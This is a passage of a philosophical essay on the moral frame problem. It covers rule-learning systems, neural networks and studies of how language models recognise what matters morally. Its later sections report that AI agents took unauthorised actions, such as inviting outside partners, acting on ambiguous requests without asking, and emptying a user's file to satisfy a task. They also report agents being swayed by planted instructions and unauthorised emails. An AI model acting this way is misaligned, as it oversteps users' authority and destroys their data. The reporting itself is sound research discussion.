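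Briggs suggests that a robot could decide how long to search by how far it trusts its operator. The robot M1, which its operator tricked into toppling a tower, could keep an estimate of that trust and use more computation to look for tricks when the estimate was low. It could lower the estimate whenever it judged that the operator was to blame for a violation, though Briggs would prefer it to detect bad intentions beforehand. This is a sensible way to limit the search, but it leaves Fodor's question open, because a robot that distrusts its operator still has to know which tricks to look for.

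The Andersons answer Fodor differently, by letting people decide what is relevant in each domain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a familiar objection that classical AI's successes came in narrow domains, where programmers knew in advance which facts could be relevant. This limitation is a serious weakness in a theory of human intelligence, because people cope with situations of every kind, but it may be an advantage for someone building a medication robot.

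How much a restriction helps depends on what the builder restricts. A robot that can only speak has few ways to do harm, whatever it overlooks, and a robot in a fenced-off area of a factory rarely meets anything unexpected. Both restrictions reduce the number of facts that matter. Limiting a robot in a patient's home to ten perceptions reduces the number of facts it considers, but just as many facts still matter.

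In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Anderson and Anderson (2019) also would not let machines act autonomously in domains where there is no consensus about what is ethically correct. This keeps machines away from some disputed questions, but agreement about ethics does not make a domain predictable. Susan Anderson used to oppose autonomous machines wherever they would have to make life-and-death decisions. By 2021 she had made an exception for driverless cars, because she argued that they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers and that everyone agrees on causing the least harm. That may be a good reason to allow them, but a public road is one of the least restricted places where a machine could work, so the case for driverless cars cannot rest on a short list of relevant features.

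### Cases that nobody foresaw

Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, say that autonomous systems will probably raise ethical issues that their designers cannot foresee. The Andersons present explicit principles as a better way to manage unanticipated behaviour than blocking bad actions one by one.

Principles do help when a new case combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way. The program in the driving example learned from the six cases and their mirror images, which are only 12 of the 18,225 combinations of differences the scales allow. It can apply its principle to all the others, but the results are not always reliable. Suppose a driver edges over the lane marking to give a wobbling cyclist more room, and the automatic control would steer back to the middle of the lane. Taking control is 2 points better for staying in lane, so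 the first clause ranks it higher. Leaving the driver in control is 2 points better for preventing harm, so the third clause ranks that higher. The principle therefore ranks each option above the other, because none of the six cases set staying in lane against preventing harm.

The Andersons acknowledge that six cases do not cover all the interactions between duties and say that further cases would refine the principle. The contradiction in the cyclist case would at least give someone a reason to investigate. An ethicist could then enter the cyclist as a seventh case, and GenEth would tighten the first clause, for instance by requiring that the option be no more than 1 point worse at preventing harm.

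The result is worse if the car's sensors miss the cyclist. The difference in harm is then 0, so the scores are the same as for the driver who weaves in and out of an empty lane, a case the car has handled correctly many times. The principle gives a clear verdict, and the car steers back towards the cyclist.

The eldercare robot could fail in the same way if a fire broke out in the patient's kitchen. It cannot detect smoke, so if her medicine was due, the scores could be the same as on any other day and the robot would remind her to take it. One of its six actions is to notify someone, but it has no input about the fire that would raise that action's score. Its designers could add a smoke detector, as they could add a check for recalled tablets, but only if they thought of it first. Susan Anderson accepts that new issues are bound to arise and that machines will need updates, but an update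 made after a failure protects only later patients.

People can also step in while the machine is working. Arkin's human override works as a stopping rule for a military robot that keeps calculating without acting, because an operator can see that it has stalled. But a robot that has overlooked an important fact does not stall, so the operator has to notice that fact in time to act on it.

The moral frame problem is easier to handle when a machine only gives advice, because a person considers each case before anything happens. Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen rate machines on two separate scales, one for autonomy and one for sensitivity to moral considerations. An autopilot has high autonomy but little moral sensitivity, while MedEthEx has the reverse. A nurse who consults MedEthEx about a patient's refusal can ignore its advice if she has information the program lacks, for example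 that the patient misheard the name of the drug. The need for a solution is greatest when a machine has high autonomy and nobody has restricted its surroundings.

The patient could supply some of the missing facts herself if the robot could take them in. A robot with ten fixed perceptions cannot register "I took them already" or "Please don't tell my son". Berlinger (2026) describes ElliQ, a companion robot for socially isolated people growing old alone at home, as one of a class of robots that use large language models to interact with people through speech. A patient can tell such a robot about her son or the packet in her handbag, but it must still recognise that what she has said bears on what it is about to do.

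## Learned relevance: neural networks and language models

Premise (5) of the argument allows that the test of relevance might not be a rule, in which case the machine relies on something besides rules. People who build neural networks can accept this. A neural network consists of many simple units that pass signals to one another, and training on examples adjusts the strengths, or *weights*, of the connections between them. The builders never write down what the network should treat as relevant, so they have to find out after training whether it has learned to respond to the right things.

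### Moral skill as pattern recognition

The philosopher Paul Churchland, in *Rules*, argues that people could not act morally by following rules even if they had all the right ones. They would have to work out which of their many rules applied and then apply it in real time, which he thinks is physically impossible for any biological creature. He imagines a basketball player who has memorised 10,000 rules about dribbling, passing and shooting, but who would find the right rule too late to use it.

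Churchland also argues that moral skill can exist without stated rules. An adult chimpanzee will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and even give the food back. He describes an aunt whose stroke had destroyed her ability to form or understand sentences, but who still comforted crying children and shared out pastries fairly. Her behavior is good evidence that she did not consult rules in words, but weaker evidence about how people learn morality, because she had learned hers while she still had language.

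On Churchland's alternative account, moral skill is trained pattern recognition. He illustrates it with a small network that recognises emotions in pictures of faces. Its 4,096 input cells each have 80 connections to a second layer, and all 327,680 connections act at once. A final layer has five cells, one for each emotion. Training has made the network sensitive to features such as the mouth and eyebrows and "blind" to almost everything else. R2D1 would have examined the background of each picture to classify it as irrelevant, whereas in this network the background has hardly any effect on the output. Horgan and Timmons would call this knowledge of what matters "morphological content".

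Churchland thinks that experience equips people with prototypes of social situations in the same way. At lunchtime in a classroom, a child sees Johnny taking a banana from the bag next to Michael. Within a second, she recognises a theft and tells Johnny off. But Michael may have stolen the banana from Johnny earlier, in which case she has scolded the victim. Churchland accepts that people often make such mistakes and may notice them only when events go against their expectations. Trained recognition therefore explains how people avoid R2D1's endless list, but it does not stop them from acting, as R1 did, before taking account of an important fact.

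We also learn little about machines from his argument about speed. He says that IBM's Deep Blue, which applied explicit rules, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 because computers are about a trillion times faster than brains. A care robot's processor is fast too, but the robot has difficulty because its designers, unlike Deep Blue's programmers, do not know every fact that could bear on its decisions.

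### Guarini's moral case classifier

Jonathan Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how people learn right from wrong without principles, and Tsu thinks a network might explain people's moral sensitivity. Marcello Guarini examined the idea by training networks to classify moral cases. He explains in *Computational Neural Modeling and the Philosophy of Ethics* (2011) that he wanted to understand how humans reason about ethics, and he leaves equipping robots to others.

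Guarini's Moral Case Classifier has 8 input units, 24 hidden units and one output unit. Another 24 units store the previous values of the hidden units and serve as a working memory. The network reads a case one phrase at a time, for example "Jill", "kills", "Jack" and then a motive or a consequence. Its vocabulary contains two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. Guarini trained the network on 59 cases to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one, then tested it on 267 others.

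Some of the cases resemble a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which kidnappers connect a person's kidneys to a famous violinist who will die if the person disconnects. Guarini trained the network to accept letting someone die to escape such a burden, but to reject killing for the same purpose. After training on four examples of each kind, it classified all 33 new cases of each kind the same way.

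Guarini also examined the network's 24 hidden units, treating the pattern of activity each case produces as a point in a 24-dimensional space. The cases differ most along one direction. Killing, revenge and the suffering of many innocent people move a case towards the impermissible end, while self-defence and escaping an imposed burden move it towards the permissible end. He was surprised that, by a statistical measure of distance, a case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, although the network classified it as impermissible.

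Guarini explains this with *contributory standards*, which specify whether a feature counts for or against an act but not how much. On his reading, killing always counts against an act in this network and escaping a burden always counts in favour. The escape has more weight in the hidden units, and the killing has more at the output. Two further tests fit this explanation. The network classified "Jill kills Jack" on its own as impermissible, and when Guarini replaced the verb with a meaningless blank and kept the escape from a burden, it classified the case as permissible.

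An extreme holist might say that the network treats killing-to-escape-a-burden as a whole whose parts make no separate contribution. Guarini replies that this would leave the orderly arrangement of the cases unexplained. Dancy's own holism is more moderate, and Guarini argues against it that contributory standards can account for a good deal of variation. For instance, planning a killing may make it worse in a bank robbery but less bad in a just war, if the planning keeps the violence within limits, though killing counts against the act in both cases. He adds that a standard can guide people only if the list of conditions that would switch it off is *surveyable*, meaning short enough to use as a premise in reasoning. He had already used this idea in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, where he doubted that Dancy's view could explain why some pairs of cases seem more alike than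 others.

These results weaken Dancy's appeal to networks, because at least one network that learned from cases seems to have acquired standards. They are less useful as evidence about morality, because Guarini chose the training verdicts, and a network trained on verdicts in which killing always counts against an act will presumably reflect that pattern. Guarini also chose every motive and consequence in the network's vocabulary for its expected moral relevance. The network therefore learned to weigh features that a person had already picked out and, like the eldercare robot with ten perceptions, never had to ignore irrelevant ones such as the colour of the walls.

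Guarini thinks that people may sense intuitively which cases are similar, and that they also reason about similarity in words, with each process correcting the other. The philosopher Andy Clark gave words a larger role in his replies to Churchland, which began in the 1990s. He accepted that moral expertise goes beyond any rules we can state, but he thought that people use stated rules to solve moral problems together, and that it is a mistake to treat these rules as failed summaries of the expertise. Suppose a nurse and a social worker disagree about whether to tell the patient's son about her missed doses. If one says "It's her private information" and the other says "He's responsible for her care", each may draw the other's attention to something they had overlooked. Churchland's own example of the abortion debate fits Clark's view rather well. Churchland says that citing rules rarely settles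 the debate, because each side is trying to make the other see the fetus as a different kind of thing. But they can do that only by talking, which includes stating moral principles.

### What today's agents can do

Language models are large neural networks trained on enormous amounts of human text. An *agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as email or a computer's command line, to carry out a task. In 2026, agents carry out open-ended tasks of the kind that defeated Dennett's robots. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports tests of 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The models achieved the user's goal in 89.2% of 2,211 runs, each limited to 16 steps. Newer models succeeded about 95% of the time on 150 programming tasks in *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026).

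None of these agents got stuck like R2D1, listing thousands of things to ignore. Machines now handle the relevance problem well enough to do a wide range of practical work without a stored rule for what is relevant. Anyone who took Dennett's story to show that machines could never do this was wrong.

The agents' success is weaker evidence that they can recognize what is morally relevant. A fact is relevant to a task if it affects whether the agent achieves its goal, but morally relevant facts often don't affect that. R1 also achieved its goal of getting the battery out of the room. Researchers therefore need other ways to test whether a system recognizes moral relevance. Some ask models to pick out what matters in a written case, while others check what agents do to things the user never mentioned.

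### Finding what matters in a written case

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) objected in *Discerning What Matters* that most moral tests omit the hardest part of the task, which is picking out what is morally relevant. A typical test case leaves out the weather and the furniture, uses loaded words such as "steal", and ends with an explicit dilemma, so nearly everything left in the text is relevant.

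In their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 cases of this kind from published collections. Members of the public and six language models answered the same questions about each case, including which features were morally relevant and how much each one mattered. The researchers picked the best human answer for each case, and 590 assessors then compared the answers in pairs. The second experiment used 12 new cases, written in less loaded language and with the relevant features scattered among irrelevant details. It also added answers from professional moral philosophers, and 586 assessors made the comparisons.

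Kilov and colleagues estimated the strength of each model relative to the public. The table shows their estimates as the share of comparisons in which an assessor would prefer the model's choice of relevant features to the public's, so 50% is a tie.

| Model | Familiar cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no significant difference |
| o1 | 56% | no significant difference |
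| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no significant difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Four models beat the public on the familiar cases. On the new cases, none beat the public and three did worse. This supports the researchers' complaint about ready-made cases, although the differences are modest. Even Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have won about two comparisons in five. The philosophers did no better than the public, so either philosophical training does not help people notice what matters or the assessors could not recognise when it had. The researchers acknowledge that differences in style may have influenced the assessors.

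Irrelevant material can affect a model's choices as well as its descriptions. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, placed short stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. After unpleasant stories, which typically described something like a foul smell, the small model Llama 3.2 3B became over 30% less likely, on average, to choose the action that followed a moral rule, even when the right answer was obvious. Neutral and pleasant stories also worsened this model's choices, so the extra text probably caused much of the effect, rather than its mood. The models had to answer "A" or "B" without first reasoning. The largest model tested, GPT-4.1, showed no significant effect on two of the three sets of questions.

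A year after the first study, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), a team with several of the same members, reached a more optimistic conclusion in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*. They asked eight newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list the morally relevant features of 1,000 cases. The models then saw the same cases with irrelevant material added: one of Shaw and colleagues' stories, extra details or an unrelated conversation. A program scored how similar in meaning the lists with and without the added material were, with 1 as the maximum. Average scores ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, compared with 0.61 for lists from unrelated cases. A much weaker model sometimes scored below 0.61, so the measure can detect failure.

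The researchers point out that a model would get a perfect score if it gave the same vague list every time. The test also uses only details that someone chose because they don't matter. So it can show that a model ignores irrelevant details, which R2D1 could not do efficiently, but not that the model would recognise the importance of an old packet of tablets in a patient's handbag.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked something closer to whether the lists are complete. They used a collection of dilemmas for which philosophers had written marking schemes of 10 to 30 points each. When models write an open-ended analysis of these dilemmas, they cover only about 60–75% of the philosophers' points. Zhu and Lazar thought this comparison unfair, since nobody fits every consideration into one answer. They asked the models to write marking schemes too, and those of three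 leading models covered 83.6–89.0% of the philosophers' points. In 100 cases chosen to favour the philosophers, the models' schemes also contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers' schemes.

This is strong evidence that models can identify the kinds of things that matter morally. But a long list can include many relevant points even if the model is poor at telling what is relevant, and R1D1 would have produced a very long list. Llama 3.2 3B covered 81.2% of the philosophers' points, not far behind the best models, yet in Shaw and colleagues' experiment an irrelevant story made it choose badly in obvious cases. A model can evidently list the relevant considerations when asked and still fail to use them when it chooses.

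A similar worry lies behind the distinction that Haas and colleagues drew in *Nature* in 2026 between *moral performance*, which is producing acceptable answers, and *moral competence*, which is producing them for morally appropriate reasons. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) reports their argument that tests of performance face a "facsimile problem", because a model may imitate moral reasoning without having stable commitments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions another of their concerns, that moral competence depends on many interacting considerations, some of them not moral. A list of considerations cannot show how a model would combine them.

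### Side effects that nobody asked about

The office tasks in *Task Success Is Not Enough* come closer to testing what agents notice when no one asks them to list the morally relevant features of a situation. In 15.2% of the runs, the agent did something the user had not authorised. For example, when the user asked it to move a review to 11 o'clock, it might also send new invitations to partners outside the company. This mistake resembles R1's more than R2D1's. The agents received a full description of the emails, events and tickets at the start, just as R1 had the bomb's position in its memory.

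Many of the failures came from ambiguous requests. For example, a user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about the "Q3 Plan", but Alice has sent two emails with that subject. The models were instructed to ask a question in such cases, but in 38.8% of them the agent acted without asking first. On the other tasks, the rate of unauthorised actions was 8.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted without authorisation in 5.5% of all its runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9%, although both usually achieved the user's goal. These figures count actions taken without permission, some of which may be harmless, such as an extra comment on a support ticket.

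Chen and colleagues looked specifically for harm. In one of their tasks, a user asks for a script that adds the contents of one file to another and renumbers the lines. Running the script twice must not add the same lines again. An agent can meet this condition by emptying the first file after copying its contents, which destroys a file the user never asked it to change. The task succeeds, and the user may not notice the loss for weeks. Across the leading models the researchers tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, only 37% of runs completed the task without the harm they were looking for.

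That figure shows that stronger models often make the same mistakes as weaker ones. It does not apply to ordinary work, because the researchers built the collection from tasks in which weaker models had already caused harm. A penalty for side effects might have stopped the model from emptying the file, since an emptied file is a clear change from what would have happened otherwise.

Agents can also treat the wrong things as relevant. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models on tasks that involved apps and personal records, then added four kinds of trouble to the same tasks. For instance, a user asks the agent to change a password to one the user has picked, and an acquaintance emails to suggest a different one. Others included instructions planted in a record and an error message that left it unclear whether an action had gone through.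 With all four present, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1's rate fell from 96.6% to 56.0%.

On average, messages from people who had no authority over the task did the most damage. An agent that adopts the acquaintance's password has read the email and given it weight it should not have. Dennett wanted a system that reliably ignores what it ought to ignore. An email about passwords is much harder to ignore than the colour of the walls, because it is about the agent's task. To disregard it, the agent must recognise that only the user is entitled to make this decision, which is a normative judgment as well as a practical one.

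### Judgement and rules in Claude's constitution

Developers of language models also have to decide how far to rely on learned judgement. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the intended values and behaviour of its Claude models. It contrasts having a model follow clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement and sound values that the model can apply in context, and Anthropic generally prefers the latter. Fortune (2026) reported that the previous constitution was a list of separate principles, such as choosing the response that is least racist or sexist.

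Anthropic argues that to exercise good judgement in a wide range of new situations, models have to generalise and apply broad principles "rather than mechanically following specific rules". It therefore tries to explain why it wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It grants that specific rules and bright lines have advantages, such as that they can make a model's actions more predictable, and Claude's constitution still contains some. The University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* mentions hard constraints, ranked priorities and a distinction between strong and weak duties.

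A rule-following machine could do very little with a text like this, because the reader has to work out what is relevant. Anthropic relies on training to enable the model to do that, and uses stated principles to direct and correct the model's judgment, much as Clark thought people use principles with one another. The hard constraints also depend on learned recognition, as Dennett's conversation-stoppers do.

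The constitution states Anthropic's intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour might not always live up to them. The tests of side effects suggest the same, since Claude models were among those that acted without authorisation in the office tasks and caused harm in the programming tasks.

### Practical wisdom

Some philosophers think that no amount of training could give a machine good judgement. In *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?*, Groff and Symons start from Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, the ability to discern what to do in a particular situation. They grant for the sake of argument that a machine could learn good habits from examples and reach the moral level of a nice teenager. A wise adult also knows when to break a rule and what to do instead. Groff and Symons hold that this ability is not based on rules or generalisation, so a machine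 can't get it from a programmer's rules or from training data.

Groff and Symons's examples are about ranking values. A man has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, but then has a chance to hear a band he has wanted to see all his life, in a place too far away for him to return the same night. At least some people would forgive him for going. A teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, and Groff and Symons expect a machine to be equally rigid. They suppose that a system learns respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another. It would then seem to need a third set to learn which matters more in a given case, and they ask whether that ranking would itself need to be ranked.

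This resembles Dreyfus's regress, with training sets in place of rules, but a network can avoid it. One training set can contain cases where values conflict, and training then adjusts all the network's weights together. Guarini's classifier learned this way how to treat killing when it was also a means of escape. Groff and Symons also claim that machine learning systems can give competing principles only arbitrary weights. In the first experiment by Kilov and colleagues, however, assessors preferred how three of the six models weighted moral features to how the public did. In the second, two models did significantly worse than the public and none did significantly better. The assessors' approval does not show that the models weighted the features wisely, but the weights can hardly have been arbitrary.

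Groff and Symons's deeper reason for their view is that practical wisdom is a rational power that no regular pattern can capture. If so, a system that only extends patterns from its training cannot have it. But they say that people develop this power over time, presumably through experience, and they do not explain what experience gives a person that it could not give a network. Dennett's complaint about appeals to the virtuous person applies here too, since calling her wise does not explain how she judges. Groff and Symons acknowledge that their argument would not settle the matter for Kantians or utilitarians, who do not need the distinction between a nice teenager and a wise adult.

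### Where the problem returns

Dennett thought the frame problem would survive the move away from stored sentences. Haselager and van Rappard argued in 1998 that it was no less serious for neural networks than for classical programs, partly because they doubted that networks could handle large amounts of complex, structured information. Language models have largely removed that doubt. They also avoid Horgan and Tienson's problem of having to retrieve items before judging them, because all the text in front of a language model can influence its next word.

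But an agent still has to decide which messages and files to open. If a notice recalling the patient's tablets is in an email the agent has not read, the model's sensitivity to text does not help. Like an experienced nurse, a trained agent has habits about where to look. It needs no further rule to apply these habits, so there is no regress, but they may still lead it to look in the wrong places.

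One might also object that a neural network still follows rules, because it is a program. A computer that runs Guarini's classifier follows exact rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and others for adjusting the weights during training. Guarini replies that these are not moral rules. With the same rules, a network could learn to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The classifier's weights hold what it has learned about killing and self-defence, and no single weight stands for a principle.

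If a network gave the right verdict on every case, the program claim would be true and morality would be codified in that sense. The criterion claim would not follow, because several billion weights, like the enormous table of cases and verdicts, would not explain why acts are wrong. The procedure claim would not follow either, because an agent that runs the network is not applying moral principles. Someone might extract contributory standards from the weights, as Guarini tried to do with 24 hidden units. Those would be principles of a sort, but they would state only which way each feature counts, so they could not settle a case by themselves.

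The second half of premise (5) is therefore true of such a network, because moral rules alone do not determine its output, even though rules of arithmetic do. This makes gaps harder to find. An engineer who reads the driving principle GenEth learned can see that its first clause takes no account of harm, and can predict that the car will give contradictory answers about the cyclist. With a language model, she has to test one case after another, and she will test only the cases she or someone else has thought of.
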